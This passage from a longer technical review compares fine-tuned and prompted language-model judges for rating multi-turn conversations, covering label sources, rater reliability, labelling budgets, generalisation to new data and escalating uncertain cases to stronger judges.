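The improvement may not come from training on dialogues, because the labels also changed when five strong models supplied new ones. A fairer test would train the same scoring layer on single replies labelled by the same five models. One of the largest gains on pairs was on MT-Bench, where accuracy rose from 80.5% to 91.9%. Those conversations contain only two questions, so the gain can't come from following a long dialogue.

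Judges trained mainly on replies don't reliably beat a prompted model of similar size. On Daily-MTD, Prometheus-2, AutoJ and SaMer all had lower rank correlations than prompted Qwen2.5 7B, though Prometheus-2 was slightly ahead of Qwen on xDial-IEval. Qwen is newer than the models these judges started from, and that may outweigh their extra training. In Sun and colleagues' study, training Qwen3 instead of Qwen2.5 on the same 700 labels raised the judge's alpha from 0.69 to 0.80, almost as much as training had added over the best prompt.

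### Small trained judges against large prompted ones

No study settles whether a fine-tuned judge beats a current frontier model at judging whole conversations. Several come close, but each lacks something important, such as the strongest models, complete dialogues or independent labels.

MTDEval performs about as well as the large prompted models on pairwise comparisons and clearly worse on MT-Bench. On Daily-MTD, it leads them by rank correlation, but GPT-4o is ahead by Pearson correlation, with 0.69 against 0.66. The prompted models had to give whole numbers from 1 to 10, which creates ties, while MTDEval gives decimals. Ties can lower a rank correlation, so part of MTDEval's lead may come from its finer scale.

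MTDEval was trained on the votes of five prompted models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Its results therefore show that a small judge can reproduce much of what large ones do at a fraction of the running cost, but not that training beats prompting in general. The natural comparison would be with all five models voting on the test conversations, which might well do better than any of them alone.

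The averages also don't show where the small judge is weak. Tang's team had judges compare 300 pairs of dialogues on ten qualities, choosing one dialogue or "Fair" each time.

| Quality | MTDEval | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 85.7% |
| Relevance | 67.7% | 85.7% |
| Logic | 68.3% | 79.7% |
| Natural conversation | 79.0% | 58.7% |
| Personal style | 75.7% | 63.0% |
| Average of all ten | 72.9% | 71.3% |

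MTDEval has a slightly higher average than GPT-4o because it agrees with people more about style, but GPT-4o is much better on accuracy and relevance. The paper's definition of relevance includes carrying context from one turn to the next, which the assistant with the almond recipe failed to do. GPT-4o is the better choice here for a developer worried about such mistakes.

Part of MTDEval's gain on these qualities may also come from learning when to answer "Fair". On safety, MTDEval agreed with people 97.7% of the time, compared with 17.7% for Llama 3 8B, a model of the same size that wasn't fine-tuned for judging. In everyday conversations, usually neither assistant says anything unsafe, so "Fair" is probably the right answer for nearly every pair. Safety accounts for about a quarter of MTDEval's lead over Llama on the ten-quality average.

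Sun and colleagues used human labels, which avoided the problem of labels from prompted judges. Their trained scoring layer on Qwen3 14B had an alpha of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the much larger Qwen3-Max with the best of three prompts. The Pearson correlations, which aren't affected by linear differences in scale, were 0.81 and 0.74, so correcting Qwen3-Max's scale wouldn't close the gap.

This is probably the best evidence for a small trained judge, but it has two serious limits. The team left out models such as GPT-5 because it couldn't send the sessions abroad. It also instructed the judges to score "only the final agent response" in light of the full dialogue, with special attention to the outcome, and the expert labels followed a rubric written for the same purpose. The task is therefore closer to judging one reply in context than to weighing every turn.

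On public data, the trained layer's advantage sometimes came mostly from matching how human raters used the scale. For ratings of how wordy an assistant was, alpha was 0.70 for the trained layer and 0.15 for Qwen3-Max, but the Pearson correlations were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.62. Adjusting Qwen3-Max's scores to have the same mean and spread as the human ones could close most of the gap in alpha. On the complexity of the assistant's language, Qwen3-Max was level with the trained layer (0.76 against 0.75).

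The DSTC12 competition is a contrary case. One team entered trained regression layers and classifiers, a prompted system and a hybrid, but its official average (0.150) was lower than that of the organisers' simply prompted Llama 3 8B (0.168). Mendonça and colleagues don't say which of the team's four systems scored 0.150, and the difference is tiny for such a small test set, so this is only weak evidence against training.

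Studies of tutoring compare fine-tuned judges with models closer to the frontier. In *AITutor-EvalKit*, Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to judge how tutors respond to a student's mistake in mathematics. It answers "yes", "to some extent" or "no" to four questions, such as whether the tutor pointed out where the mistake was. Its answers matched human labels 72% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-5 and 47% for Prometheus-2.

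The trained model's lead over GPT-5 shrinks to 0.02 (0.60 against 0.58) in macro F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight. This suggests that the trained model partly learned how often annotators give each answer, which is easy to learn from training labels but which a prompted judge has to guess. The training and test labels also came from the same dataset, and the judges assessed single replies in context rather than whole conversations.

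In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), ten people, from master's students to professors, compared tutors' replies. The same small judge again agreed with people better than GPT-5 did, with a kappa of 0.52 against 0.44. But GPT-5 was also one of the tutors. As a judge, it usually ranked itself above the researchers' best tutor, while the small judge more often ranked the researchers' tutor higher. If GPT-5 favours its own replies, that may partly explain its lower kappa, rather than its lack of fine-tuning.

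Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied complete sessions, but with a coding agent instead of a chatbot. They trained simple statistical models on 1,747 sessions that users had rated out of five stars. The models used 15 features, including the user's mood, whether the agent had ignored an instruction, and signs of progress such as saving code to the project. These models predicted the ratings better than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the full record of each session.

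In that comparison, the statistical models had been trained on users' ratings, but they also received a short list of relevant facts, which the prompted judges had to find in records that can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Giving o3 the same 15 features would show how much the training itself contributed.

Prompted models have also improved since many of these studies. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did relatively poorly at estimating user satisfaction, even with three examples in the prompt. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated 150 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks for simulated users. The rank correlation between people was 0.85 for satisfaction. Without fine-tuning, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.846 and GPT-5.5 reached 0.827. A trained judge could improve little on that unless it predicted the average of several raters better than one person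 can.

But people's ratings of satisfaction, clarity and three similar qualities were only weakly related to whether the agents had completed their tasks, with correlations of at most 0.17 in either direction. Training a judge on more of these ratings would therefore teach it to predict scores that are a poor guide to success. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged the agents with the relevant policies in view, their verdicts followed success much more closely. This improvement came from asking a different question and giving the judges better information, without more satisfaction labels.

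Judges have far more room to improve on the half-hour conversations between strangers, where the best prompted judge had a rank correlation of only 0.32. Züfle and colleagues chose not to fine-tune any judge, to avoid overfitting it to a single collection, so their results can't show whether training would help on these conversations.

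## Where do the training labels come from, and what do they cost?

To fine-tune a judge, a developer needs conversations labeled with verdicts. Participants can rate their own conversations, paid outsiders can rate them, other language models can judge them, or the developer can generate conversations that contain a known flaw. These labels differ in price and in what they measure, so a cheaper label can't always replace a more expensive one.

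| Source of labels | What the label measures | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | How the conversation went for someone with a stake in it | Little or nothing per rating | Usually only one opinion per conversation |
| Outside raters or experts | How the transcript looks to a careful reader | Minutes of paid time per rater and dialogue | Raters disagree, and they don't know what the user wanted |
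| Other language models | What those models prefer | Cents per verdict | Biases that the models share |
| Planted flaws | Whether a known fault is present | A few model calls per dialogue, many of them wasted | Only covers faults that someone thought of |

### Participants' own ratings

The rating a user leaves at the end of a chat is often the cheapest human label, and it reflects things the user knows that aren't in the transcript. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, had a language model play the user. The simulated user rated each result against the full need it had been given, while two people and a separate judge model rated the same results as outside observers. The simulated user's ratings separated successes from failures better than the observers' ratings did. This suggests that knowing the full need helps a rater, but because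 the user was a model, it doesn't show that human users rate reliably.

Outsiders can't easily reproduce participants' labels. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), people labelled their own emotions during customer service conversations, and three outsiders labelled the same messages. Agreement between a participant and an outsider was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three outside annotators rated each dialogue as if they were the user. That instruction makes the question clearer, but the annotators still have to infer what the user wanted or already knew.

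A chat with an assistant has only one user, so there is no second user's rating to average with the first. Many users of a live product also won't leave a rating, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

### Outside raters disagree a lot

Developers can hire as many outside raters as they can afford, and using several also shows how much people disagree. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) describe one of the largest collections of such ratings, UPHELD, in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. They had professional scriptwriters from the freelance marketplace Upwork write natural conversations of about 11 messages each about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription. Models then read each conversation up to some point and wrote the next message. Five raters compared each of about 30,700 model messages with the writer's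 original on content and style, and decided whether it was a reasonable way to continue.

The average kappa between raters was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the items, even though the team had run two paid pilot studies and simplified the questions as a result. The team cut the style scale to three levels because raters found five levels confusing, and made reasonableness a yes-or-no question because raters struggled to rank two reasonable messages.

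Prompted judges matched the raters' most common answer much more often when the raters agreed with each other:

| Agreement among the five raters | Judge scoring from 1 to 5 | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two agree | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four agree | 38% | 80% |
| All five agree | 63% | 93% |

Label noise explains some of this. If only two of five people chose the winning answer, another five might well have chosen a different one. But the unanimous items are also easier. Raters agreed most about messages that the team had picked at random or made by rephrasing the writer's own words, and both kinds are easy to recognise. Noise also can't explain why the judge that scored from 1 to 5 missed 37% of the unanimous items.

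The UPHELD labels mostly measure similarity to the writer's message, not quality. In one example, a user asks how to check whether a printer is the default. The model explains the same steps as the writer in more detail, and a rater calls this a reasonable continuation but gives it 3 out of 5 for content and the lowest mark for style. This affects which judge looks best. A simple measure of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.58 with the content ratings, compared with 0.40 for the best prompted judge. Subasic and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.63 by training a model to combine all twelve of their automatic measures.

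UPHELD's raters judged single messages, but people seem to agree no better about whole dialogues. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people paid $12 an hour compared each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same". They agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. Excluding ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time.

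More specific questions help annotators agree. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, experts agreed with each other 77–88% of the time when they only had to decide whether a speaker had kept to its role. Expertise alone doesn't ensure agreement. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians rating answers to patients' questions agreed well about whether an answer was correct (0.74 on a version of kappa) but poorly about whether it communicated the risks (0.24).

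### How noise limits measured agreement

In *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) had three crowdworkers rate each of 5,000 chatbot replies. The median rank correlation between two raters was 0.40, so even a perfect judge would agree only moderately with such noisy ratings.

To see why, treat each rating as the true quality of the text plus a random error, with variances of σ²_T and σ²_E. The reliability *ρ* of a single rater is the share of the variance that comes from true quality. It equals the correlation we would expect between two interchangeable raters. A perfect judge would return the true quality every time, and its correlation with one person's ratings would be the square root of the reliability:

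$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}, \qquad r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If the reliability is 0.4, no judge can be expected to correlate with the labels above √0.4 = 0.63. Averaging the ratings of *k* people reduces the random error. The reliability of the average is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For three raters, that is 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the limit rises to √0.67 = 0.82. The last column shows the result for a good but imperfect judge, whose correlation with true quality is 0.70.

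| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest expected correlation | Expected correlation for the imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The judge is equally good in every row, so the difference between a correlation of 0.44 in one study and 0.61 in another could come entirely from the number of raters.

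Deriu and Cieliebak trained a judge on their ratings, and its rank correlation with the labels was 0.58. Each label combined three ratings, giving more weight to raters who seemed reliable, so the highest correlation a judge could reach was probably between 0.63 and 0.82. The judge therefore reached roughly 70–90% of that maximum.

Ratings of whole dialogues can be even noisier. Müller and colleagues estimated single-rater reliability for outside ratings of conversations with recommender systems. It ranged from 0.12 for how human the system seemed to 0.30 for satisfaction and accuracy, so the limits for a judge are about 0.35 and 0.55. Averaging over the raters (about five per dialogue, judging by the figures) raised the reliabilities to 0.41 and 0.69, and the limits to 0.64 and 0.83. (The paper also reports an intraclass correlation, another measure of reliability, of exactly 0.00 for all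 but one quality. That is hard to square with its other figures.)

If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.4, two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, but a perfect judge's scores correlate with one person's ratings at 0.63. The two judges in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, which matched individual raters 59.0% of the time on average, probably benefited from this gap.

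All of this assumes that raters make independent errors. If every outsider is charmed by a friendly assistant and overlooks the almonds in the last recipe, their ratings will be very reliable but wrong. Adding raters won't fix this, and a judge that makes the same error can even exceed the limit.

### Labels from other language models

The training data for MTDEval, the judge that learned from five prompted models, contains no human labels. Tang and colleagues started with 831,000 Chinese conversations, kept coherent ones of 2 to 10 turns, and used DeepSeek-V3 to translate them into English. Four models then wrote alternative replies of noticeably different quality. The team kept only pairs of replies that differed in length by at most ten words, so that the judge couldn't learn to prefer longer replies.

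The five labelling models compared the two versions of each conversation in both orders, on ten qualities and overall. After dropping the pairs with inconsistent answers, the team balanced the rest so that about 40% of the labels favoured each side and 20% were ties. This left 11,331 pairs. Labelling them took more than 113,000 model calls, not counting the calls for the dropped pairs.

The order check removes position bias, but it probably also removes many of the closest comparisons, because a model is most likely to change its answer when two conversations are about equally good. A judge trained on the remaining pairs has few close calls to learn from. The models also used different thresholds for a tie. DeepSeek-R1 rated 14% of the final pairs as equal, compared with 25% for GPT-4o.

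Adding or removing one labelling model barely changed MTDEval's correlations with human ratings. Adding o4-mini as a sixth raised them by less than 0.01, and removing DeepSeek-R1, the most reliable of the original five, lowered them by at most 0.02. A developer could probably save money by using three or four models.

A judge trained on such labels learns any bias or error that the labelling models share, such as the DSTC12 judges' preference for Mistral's model. If all the labelling models miss the connection between the almonds and the allergy, the training data will include the dinner conversation as a good one.

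Tang and colleagues used different models to write and judge the replies, because models tend to rate their own output more highly. But GPT-4o judged replies by GPT-4o mini, and newer Claude and Gemini models judged replies by older versions. If models also rate output from their own family more highly, some of that bias may have remained.

### Flaws planted on purpose

A developer who plants a flaw in a conversation knows the right answer in advance, so the label doesn't depend on raters agreeing. The label can still be wrong if the generator didn't follow its instructions. Tang and colleagues kept 652 of 1,200 generated pairs for *RankJudge*. GPT-5.5 rejected 6 pairs because the plans were inconsistent, 163 because the conversations didn't follow their plans, and 210 because they contained claims that the source didn't support.

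The share of pairs kept depended heavily on the type of flaw. Of 171 pairs with an unnecessary refusal, 140 (82%) were kept, compared with only 30 of 174 (17%) with a disorganised answer. A refusal is either present or absent, but a disorganised answer has to contain the same facts as a good one in a worse order. If the disorder was too mild, the checker didn't count it as a flaw. If it was too severe, the answer tended to lose or distort a fact, which is a different flaw. At these rates, 100 usable pairs take about 120 attempts for refusals and 580 for disorganised answers.

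Some bad labels got through the automatic checks. In the researchers' audit of 120 random pairs, 17 (14%) were faulty or ambiguous, 11 of them meant to show a missed clarification. If the unchecked pairs had the same fault rate, they contained about 83 more. Dropping the hardest 5% removed at most 34 of these, so around 50 of the final 652 pairs (7–8%) may still have a doubtful label. Not all of these would mislead a judge, because an ambiguous pair can have a clear winner even when the type of flaw is unclear. But the audit may have missed some errors, because the researchers could see the intended answers and the judges' verdicts, and only one person read each pair.

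Tang and colleagues also tested whether noisy labels harm training. They sorted the pairs by how often judges got them wrong and took 100 from each of three bands: the hardest 20%, the next 20% and the easiest 60%. The audit had found most of the bad labels among the hardest pairs. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each band with LoRA and tested each version on pairs that had passed the audit. The model trained on the easiest and cleanest band scored more than twice as high as the one trained on the hardest and noisiest.

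The paper treats this as evidence of label noise, but the bands differ in other ways. A small model may learn little from examples that much larger models get wrong, even if the labels are right. The hardest pairs also contain more missed clarifications and disorganised answers, and fewer refusals and invented facts, so a judge trained on them would be poorly prepared for a test set with all seven flaws. One could isolate the effect of noise by deliberately mislabelling some of the easiest band and training again.

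Planted flaws also show which conversation is worse, but not by how much. In the dialogues by Burdisso and colleagues, for example, people rated early deviations far lower than late ones. A developer who wants scores on the scale people use still needs some human ratings.

### A worked budget

The following figures are assumptions chosen to show how the costs add up. Three raters earn $30 an hour, reading and rating a complete dialogue takes 10 minutes, and a single reply takes 1.5 minutes. The trained judge costs $0.028 less per verdict than a prompted one, for example $0.002 instead of $0.030.

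| | Complete dialogues | Single replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Rating time, three raters | 1,000 hours | 150 hours |
| Cost of labels | $30,000 | $4,500 |
| Verdicts needed to recover the cost | 1.07 million | 161,000 |

The last row comes from dividing the cost *C* of the labels by the saving *s* per verdict:

$$N = \frac{C}{s} = \frac{30{,}000}{0.028} \approx 1{,}070{,}000$$

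Rating single replies costs less here because the raters judge far fewer of them. Rating every reply in 2,000 nine-turn dialogues separately would cost $40,500, more than rating the same dialogues whole.

The time per rating varies a lot. The 1.5 minutes assumed here for a reply is at the upper end of what Deriu and Cieliebak assumed when they paid 15 cents per rating. Physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues took about four minutes to rate an answer of a paragraph or two. At their rate of $25 an hour, each rating cost $1.66, more than twice the $0.75 assumed here. The ten minutes assumed for a dialogue is too short for a half-hour conversation. Reading 5,000 words takes about 20 minutes, so the dialogue labels would cost at least $60,000. Paying raters $12 an hour would reduce the original $30,000 estimate to $12,000.

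The break-even point depends even more on which prompted judge the trained one replaces. In *RankJudge*, Gemma 4 31B cost $0.0023 per comparison. Replacing it with a trained judge that costs $0.002 would save only $0.0003 per verdict, so the savings would cover the cost of the dialogue labels after 100 million verdicts.

Labels from models are far cheaper. At an assumed 3 cents per call, labeling MTDEval's 11,331 pairs would cost about $3,400. Having three people read both conversations in every pair would cost about $340,000 at the rates above, though MTDEval's dialogues are short and would probably take less than ten minutes each.

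### Making a small budget go further

For the same $30,000, a developer could buy one rating for each of 6,000 dialogues instead of three for each of 2,000. This may work well for training, because random errors in the labels tend to cancel out when the judge learns from many similar dialogues. It works less well for testing, because the errors in single ratings limit the measured correlation between the judge and human raters.

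A learning curve helps the developer decide when to stop labeling. The developer labels dialogues in batches, trains the judge on 250, 500, 1,000 and so on, and checks after each step whether it still improves on a fixed test set. Jia and colleagues' two training sets provide two points on such a curve. Two of their four models barely improved with the extra labels in the larger set.

Raters can also judge just part of each text. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings of three sentences per answer correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six, at about half the cost. But rating six sentences took nearly twice as long as giving the whole answer one overall rating, so rating three saved almost nothing by comparison. Partial rating is also risky for conversations. A rater who sees three randomly chosen replies from the nine-turn dinner dialogue has only a one-in-three chance of seeing the one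 with the almond biscuits.

Active selection means paying people to label only the most informative examples. One method is to run two prompted judges and send people the cases where the judges disagree. The two judges in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* agreed on 74% of the pairs, and on those their verdict matched people's 83.2% of the time when ties were excluded. If the same split held for the 2,000 dialogues in the budget, people would need to rate only 520 of them, for $7,800. But the developer would miss the errors that both judges make. The cases sent to people would also be the hardest, which people tend to label least consistently. Having people check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree would at least show how common the shared errors are.

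A small set of human labels can also improve a large set of machine labels. Burdisso and colleagues used such a set to choose the judge that labelled their whole collection. Human ratings can correct an average too. Suppose a model gives 10,000 dialogues an average score of 4.1 out of 5, but its scores average 0.6 points too high on a random 200 that people also rated. The best estimate for the whole set is then 3.5. Like the calibration by Züfle and colleagues, this correction needs few human labels but can't fix errors in how the model ranks the dialogues, so a judge trained on the corrected labels would still learn those errors.

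### Test labels are needed even without training

A developer who uses a prompted judge as it is still has to check whether it agrees with people on the task. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compared several prompted judges with human ratings of how clinicians communicate. Agreement varied with the model and the quality being rated. The highest correlation any judge reached was 0.80 for empowering the patient and 0.60 for being explicit. The team chose GPT-5.4 because its scores were closest to people's on average, though its overall correlation of 0.76 was slightly below the best (0.77). The team needed the human ratings to make this choice and to find out that explicitness was the weak point.

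A test set can be much smaller than a training set. For MTDEval's, Tang and colleagues paid ten students in gift cards to chat with two chatbots, which comes to about $720 for 1,080 dialogues. They then paid five language researchers a total of $750 to label a selection. All five agreed on the overall verdict 45% of the time, and at least three agreed every time. (The paper gives the size of the selection as 600 dialogues, but at the stated rate of 50 cents per dialogue, $750 covers only 300 verdicts from each researcher. That fits 300 pairs.)

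At the rates in the budget, three ratings for each of 200 dialogues would cost $3,000. If a judge's correlation with these labels is 0.50, the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.60. That interval is narrow enough to reject a bad judge, but not to choose between two similar ones.

Test labels should come from the people whose opinion matters for the application, such as users if the judge is meant to predict satisfaction, or experts if it is meant to catch medical errors. They should not come from the models that labelled the training data, because a judge trained on GPT-4o's verdicts and tested on more of them would be marked correct whenever it repeated one of GPT-4o's mistakes.

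## Does a fine-tuned judge still work on conversations unlike its training data?

A test set taken from the same conversations as the training data can't show how well a fine-tuned judge will work when the conversations or the rubric change. For example, a judge trained on conversations with a cooking assistant may learn that one dangerous ingredient outweighs eight good replies. The developer might then use it on a travel assistant, where the equivalent fault is a flight that leaves before the connecting train arrives. The developer might also rewrite the rubric, a new version of the assistant might answer in bullet points, or serious faults might drop from one conversation in four to one in a hundred.

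MTDEval, which was trained on everyday chats, ranked similar chats better than GPT-4o did, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on MT-Bench, where many questions are about subjects such as coding and mathematics.

### The 2024 case against fine-tuned judges

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) argued in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. They tested four judges that other researchers had trained on single replies, running each on the others' test sets and on MT-Bench, the only one of these tests with a follow-up question.

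| Judge | What it learned to do | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test (correlation) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Grade two replies together | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM 7B | Choose the better of two | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | Choose and grade | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus 13B | Grade one reply | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
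| GPT-4, prompted | – | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 at grading single replies but did badly at choosing the better of two. This was partly a problem of format, because grading the two replies separately and comparing the grades raised its accuracy on the JudgeLM test from 24.6% to 54.2%. GPT-4 scored 84.2% on the same test, but that figure is inflated because GPT-4 supplied the labels. On MT-Bench, all four fine-tuned judges were 12 to 18 points behind GPT-4.

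New instructions often had no effect on the fine-tuned judges. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual format when asked to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. Giving Auto-J a prompt about made-up facts changed its accuracy by less than 1.5 points on three tests of detecting them. The paper concludes that such judges have lost the ability to follow instructions, but that goes a little too far, because a tailored prompt raised Auto-J's score on a safety test from 71.8% to 86.9%.

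To support the comparison with a classifier, Huang's team trained DeBERTa, which is 20 times smaller than the language model and can't write text, on the same data. It scored within about a point of the language model on three of the four test sets. It did much worse on the fourth, probably because many of those texts exceeded its limit of 512 tokens, as most conversations would.

Two models can be equally accurate and still work differently, so comparing their errors is more informative than comparing their accuracy. On the Prometheus test, DeBERTa's scores and the language model's scores each had a correlation of about 0.83 with the labels. If their errors were unrelated, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of about 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69 with each other. The correlation was 0.95, so the models made largely the same mistakes. The training data affected the verdicts far more than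 the choice of model did.

### Stronger assistants, new questions and new styles

These judges were small models from 2023, each trained on one dataset. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used newer models and changed one thing at a time. They trained three open models, each with three methods, to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The main dataset consisted of olympiad-style mathematics problems. Some answers came from weak models, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and others from strong models, which solved 42–50%. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising the stronger model.

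All nine judges trained on the weak models' answers were less accurate on the strong models' answers. Strong models may simply make subtler mistakes, which would be hard to spot whatever the training. But eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers were also less accurate on weak ones, and subtlety can't explain that. Suppose unfamiliar answers cost a judge *m* points in either direction, and strong answers are *d* points harder in themselves:

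$$\text{drop}_{\text{weak}\to\text{strong}} = m + d, \qquad \text{drop}_{\text{strong}\to\text{weak}} = m - d$$

If the two drops were 9 and 3 points, for example, unfamiliarity would account for 6 points and difficulty for 3. Whenever the second drop is above zero, unfamiliarity matters more than difficulty.

Retraining on the strong models' answers helped every judge. The gain was small with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but it reached 7.6 points for the largest model with direct preference optimisation, which trains the judge to favour a correct judgement over an incorrect one. The retrained judges lost little or nothing on the old answers. Developers may not have to start again each time, since training the old judge further on new answers worked about as well for two of the three models.

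Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on problems they hadn't seen in training than on new answers to problems they had. A developer who puts conversations about the same few tasks in both the training and test sets may therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy. The drop may be larger or smaller for conversations, because they usually don't have one right answer as these problems do.

An assistant's style can change without any change in its ability. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured several biases in five prompted judges. The largest was a bias about style, mostly a preference for markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose. A fine-tuned judge can pick up the same preference from its labels. If the better assistant in the training data used bullet points, training rewards the judge for noticing them, and the judge will give the next assistant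 that uses them a higher score even if its answers are no better.

Prompted judges also have trouble with new rubrics. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) compared judges' verdicts on a single rule with their verdicts on a longer list containing that rule. In one conversation, an assistant encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but none when given the full list. Every judge they tested became less consistent as the list grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. Training a judge further and writing clearer rules both helped, but asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably help. Training can therefore improve how a judge applies written rules, although the results from Huang's four judges gave little reason to expect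 this. Because a verdict on one rule can change when other rules are added, developers should test each rule as part of the complete rubric.

### Decision models

The 14 decision models in Subramanian's November 2026 study are classifiers that return probabilities instead of text, but users can give them any number of questions, each with a yes-or-no answer, a list of options or a scale. The best models' probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Jev's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.9 points, compared with 3.8 to 8.7 for Claude and GPT judges.

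The model Kev-4B is a direct test of whether broad training carries over to judging. Its developer trained it on public classification datasets, policy records, consumer complaints and similar material, but not on human preferences between replies. On LLMBar, where the judge must find the reply that follows the user's instruction, accuracy rose from about 50%, no better than chance, before this training to 71.8% after it. Accuracy at picking the best of four replies fell from 60.7% to 57.3%.

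Five of the 14 models were statistically tied with GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off on all five main tests of choosing between replies. The table shows three of those five models, with Kev-4B for comparison. JudgeBench contains hard questions, each with one correct reply and one incorrect reply.

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 88.3% | 69.8% |
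| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 87.4% | 70.8% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.1% | 87.1% | 70.8% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 71.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 81.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 71.8% |

The LLMBar results are much better than those of 2024, when none of Huang's four judges scored above 70% even on the benchmark's ordinary pairs and all scored below 50% on its deceptive ones. Some of the improvement must come from newer and often larger underlying models.

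Nearly all of these benchmarks score single replies. On long inputs, the tie with GPT-5.6 no longer holds, and even the strongest decision models scored 10 to 12 points lower. Kev-4B kept up at 4,000 tokens but lost about 20 points at 8,000, roughly half an hour of conversation. GPT-5.6 stayed at around 81% at every length.

The study's closest test to judging a whole conversation used 292 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, which experts had labeled for success. pplx-decider ranked a successful record above a failed one 92% of the time, not significantly different from Opus or from GPT-5.6 with reasoning. Subramanian had cut the agents' reasoning and the final web page to a fixed length, so the test avoids much of the difficulty of judging long records. The result suggests that a decision model can judge a sequence of steps if something else first reduces it to the relevant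 parts.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Good probabilities make escalation possible. A cheap judge reads every conversation and keeps the verdicts it is confident about, and a strong judge decides the rest. If the cheap judge passes on a share *q*, the accuracy of the whole system is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{kept}} + q\,A_{\text{passed on}}$$

Suppose the fine-tuned judge sends 17% of the cases to the strong judge and is right on 95% of those it keeps. If the strong judge is right on 75% of the hard cases it receives, the system is right 0.83 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.75 ≈ 92% of the time.

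Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the half of the cases that the fine-tuned judge was least sure of. With JudgeLM as the fine-tuned judge, average accuracy on four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9% on its own. Sending GPT-4 a random half would have given about 74.3%, so picking the uncertain cases added roughly 3 points.

Subramanian's cheap judges were better, and so were the combined results. On LLMBar, pplx-decider passed 17% of the items to Opus 5.5, and the pair matched the accuracy of Opus alone (91.7%) at about a fifth of the cost. JudgeBench was harder for the cheap judges. They passed 41–60% of the items to Opus, and the combined accuracy was 91.5–92.3%, below the 94.4% for Opus alone.

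The threshold for escalating a case transferred to new data less well than the models did. Subramanian set each threshold on a small set of labelled items and then froze it. On RewardBench 2, the best-of-four test, those items happened to be easier than the rest, and Jev escalated nothing. The paper recommends setting the threshold on a few hundred labelled items from the target data.

Before relying on this for whole dialogues, a developer would have to test several things, starting with whether the cheap judge is unsure when it is wrong. A judge that misses the link between the nut allergy and the almonds will pass the dialogue with high confidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 dialogues have a serious fault, and the cheap judge misses 40 of them but is uncertain about only 10 of those 40. At least 30 faults get through, however good the strong judge is. To find out how common these confident misses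 are, people would have to label a random sample of the dialogues that the cheap judge kept, at several lengths.

The strong judge also has to be better at the length in question. On the long inputs, Opus was only 1 point ahead of Jev, which isn't a significant difference, so passing cases from Jev to Opus might not help. GPT-5.6 would have been a better choice.

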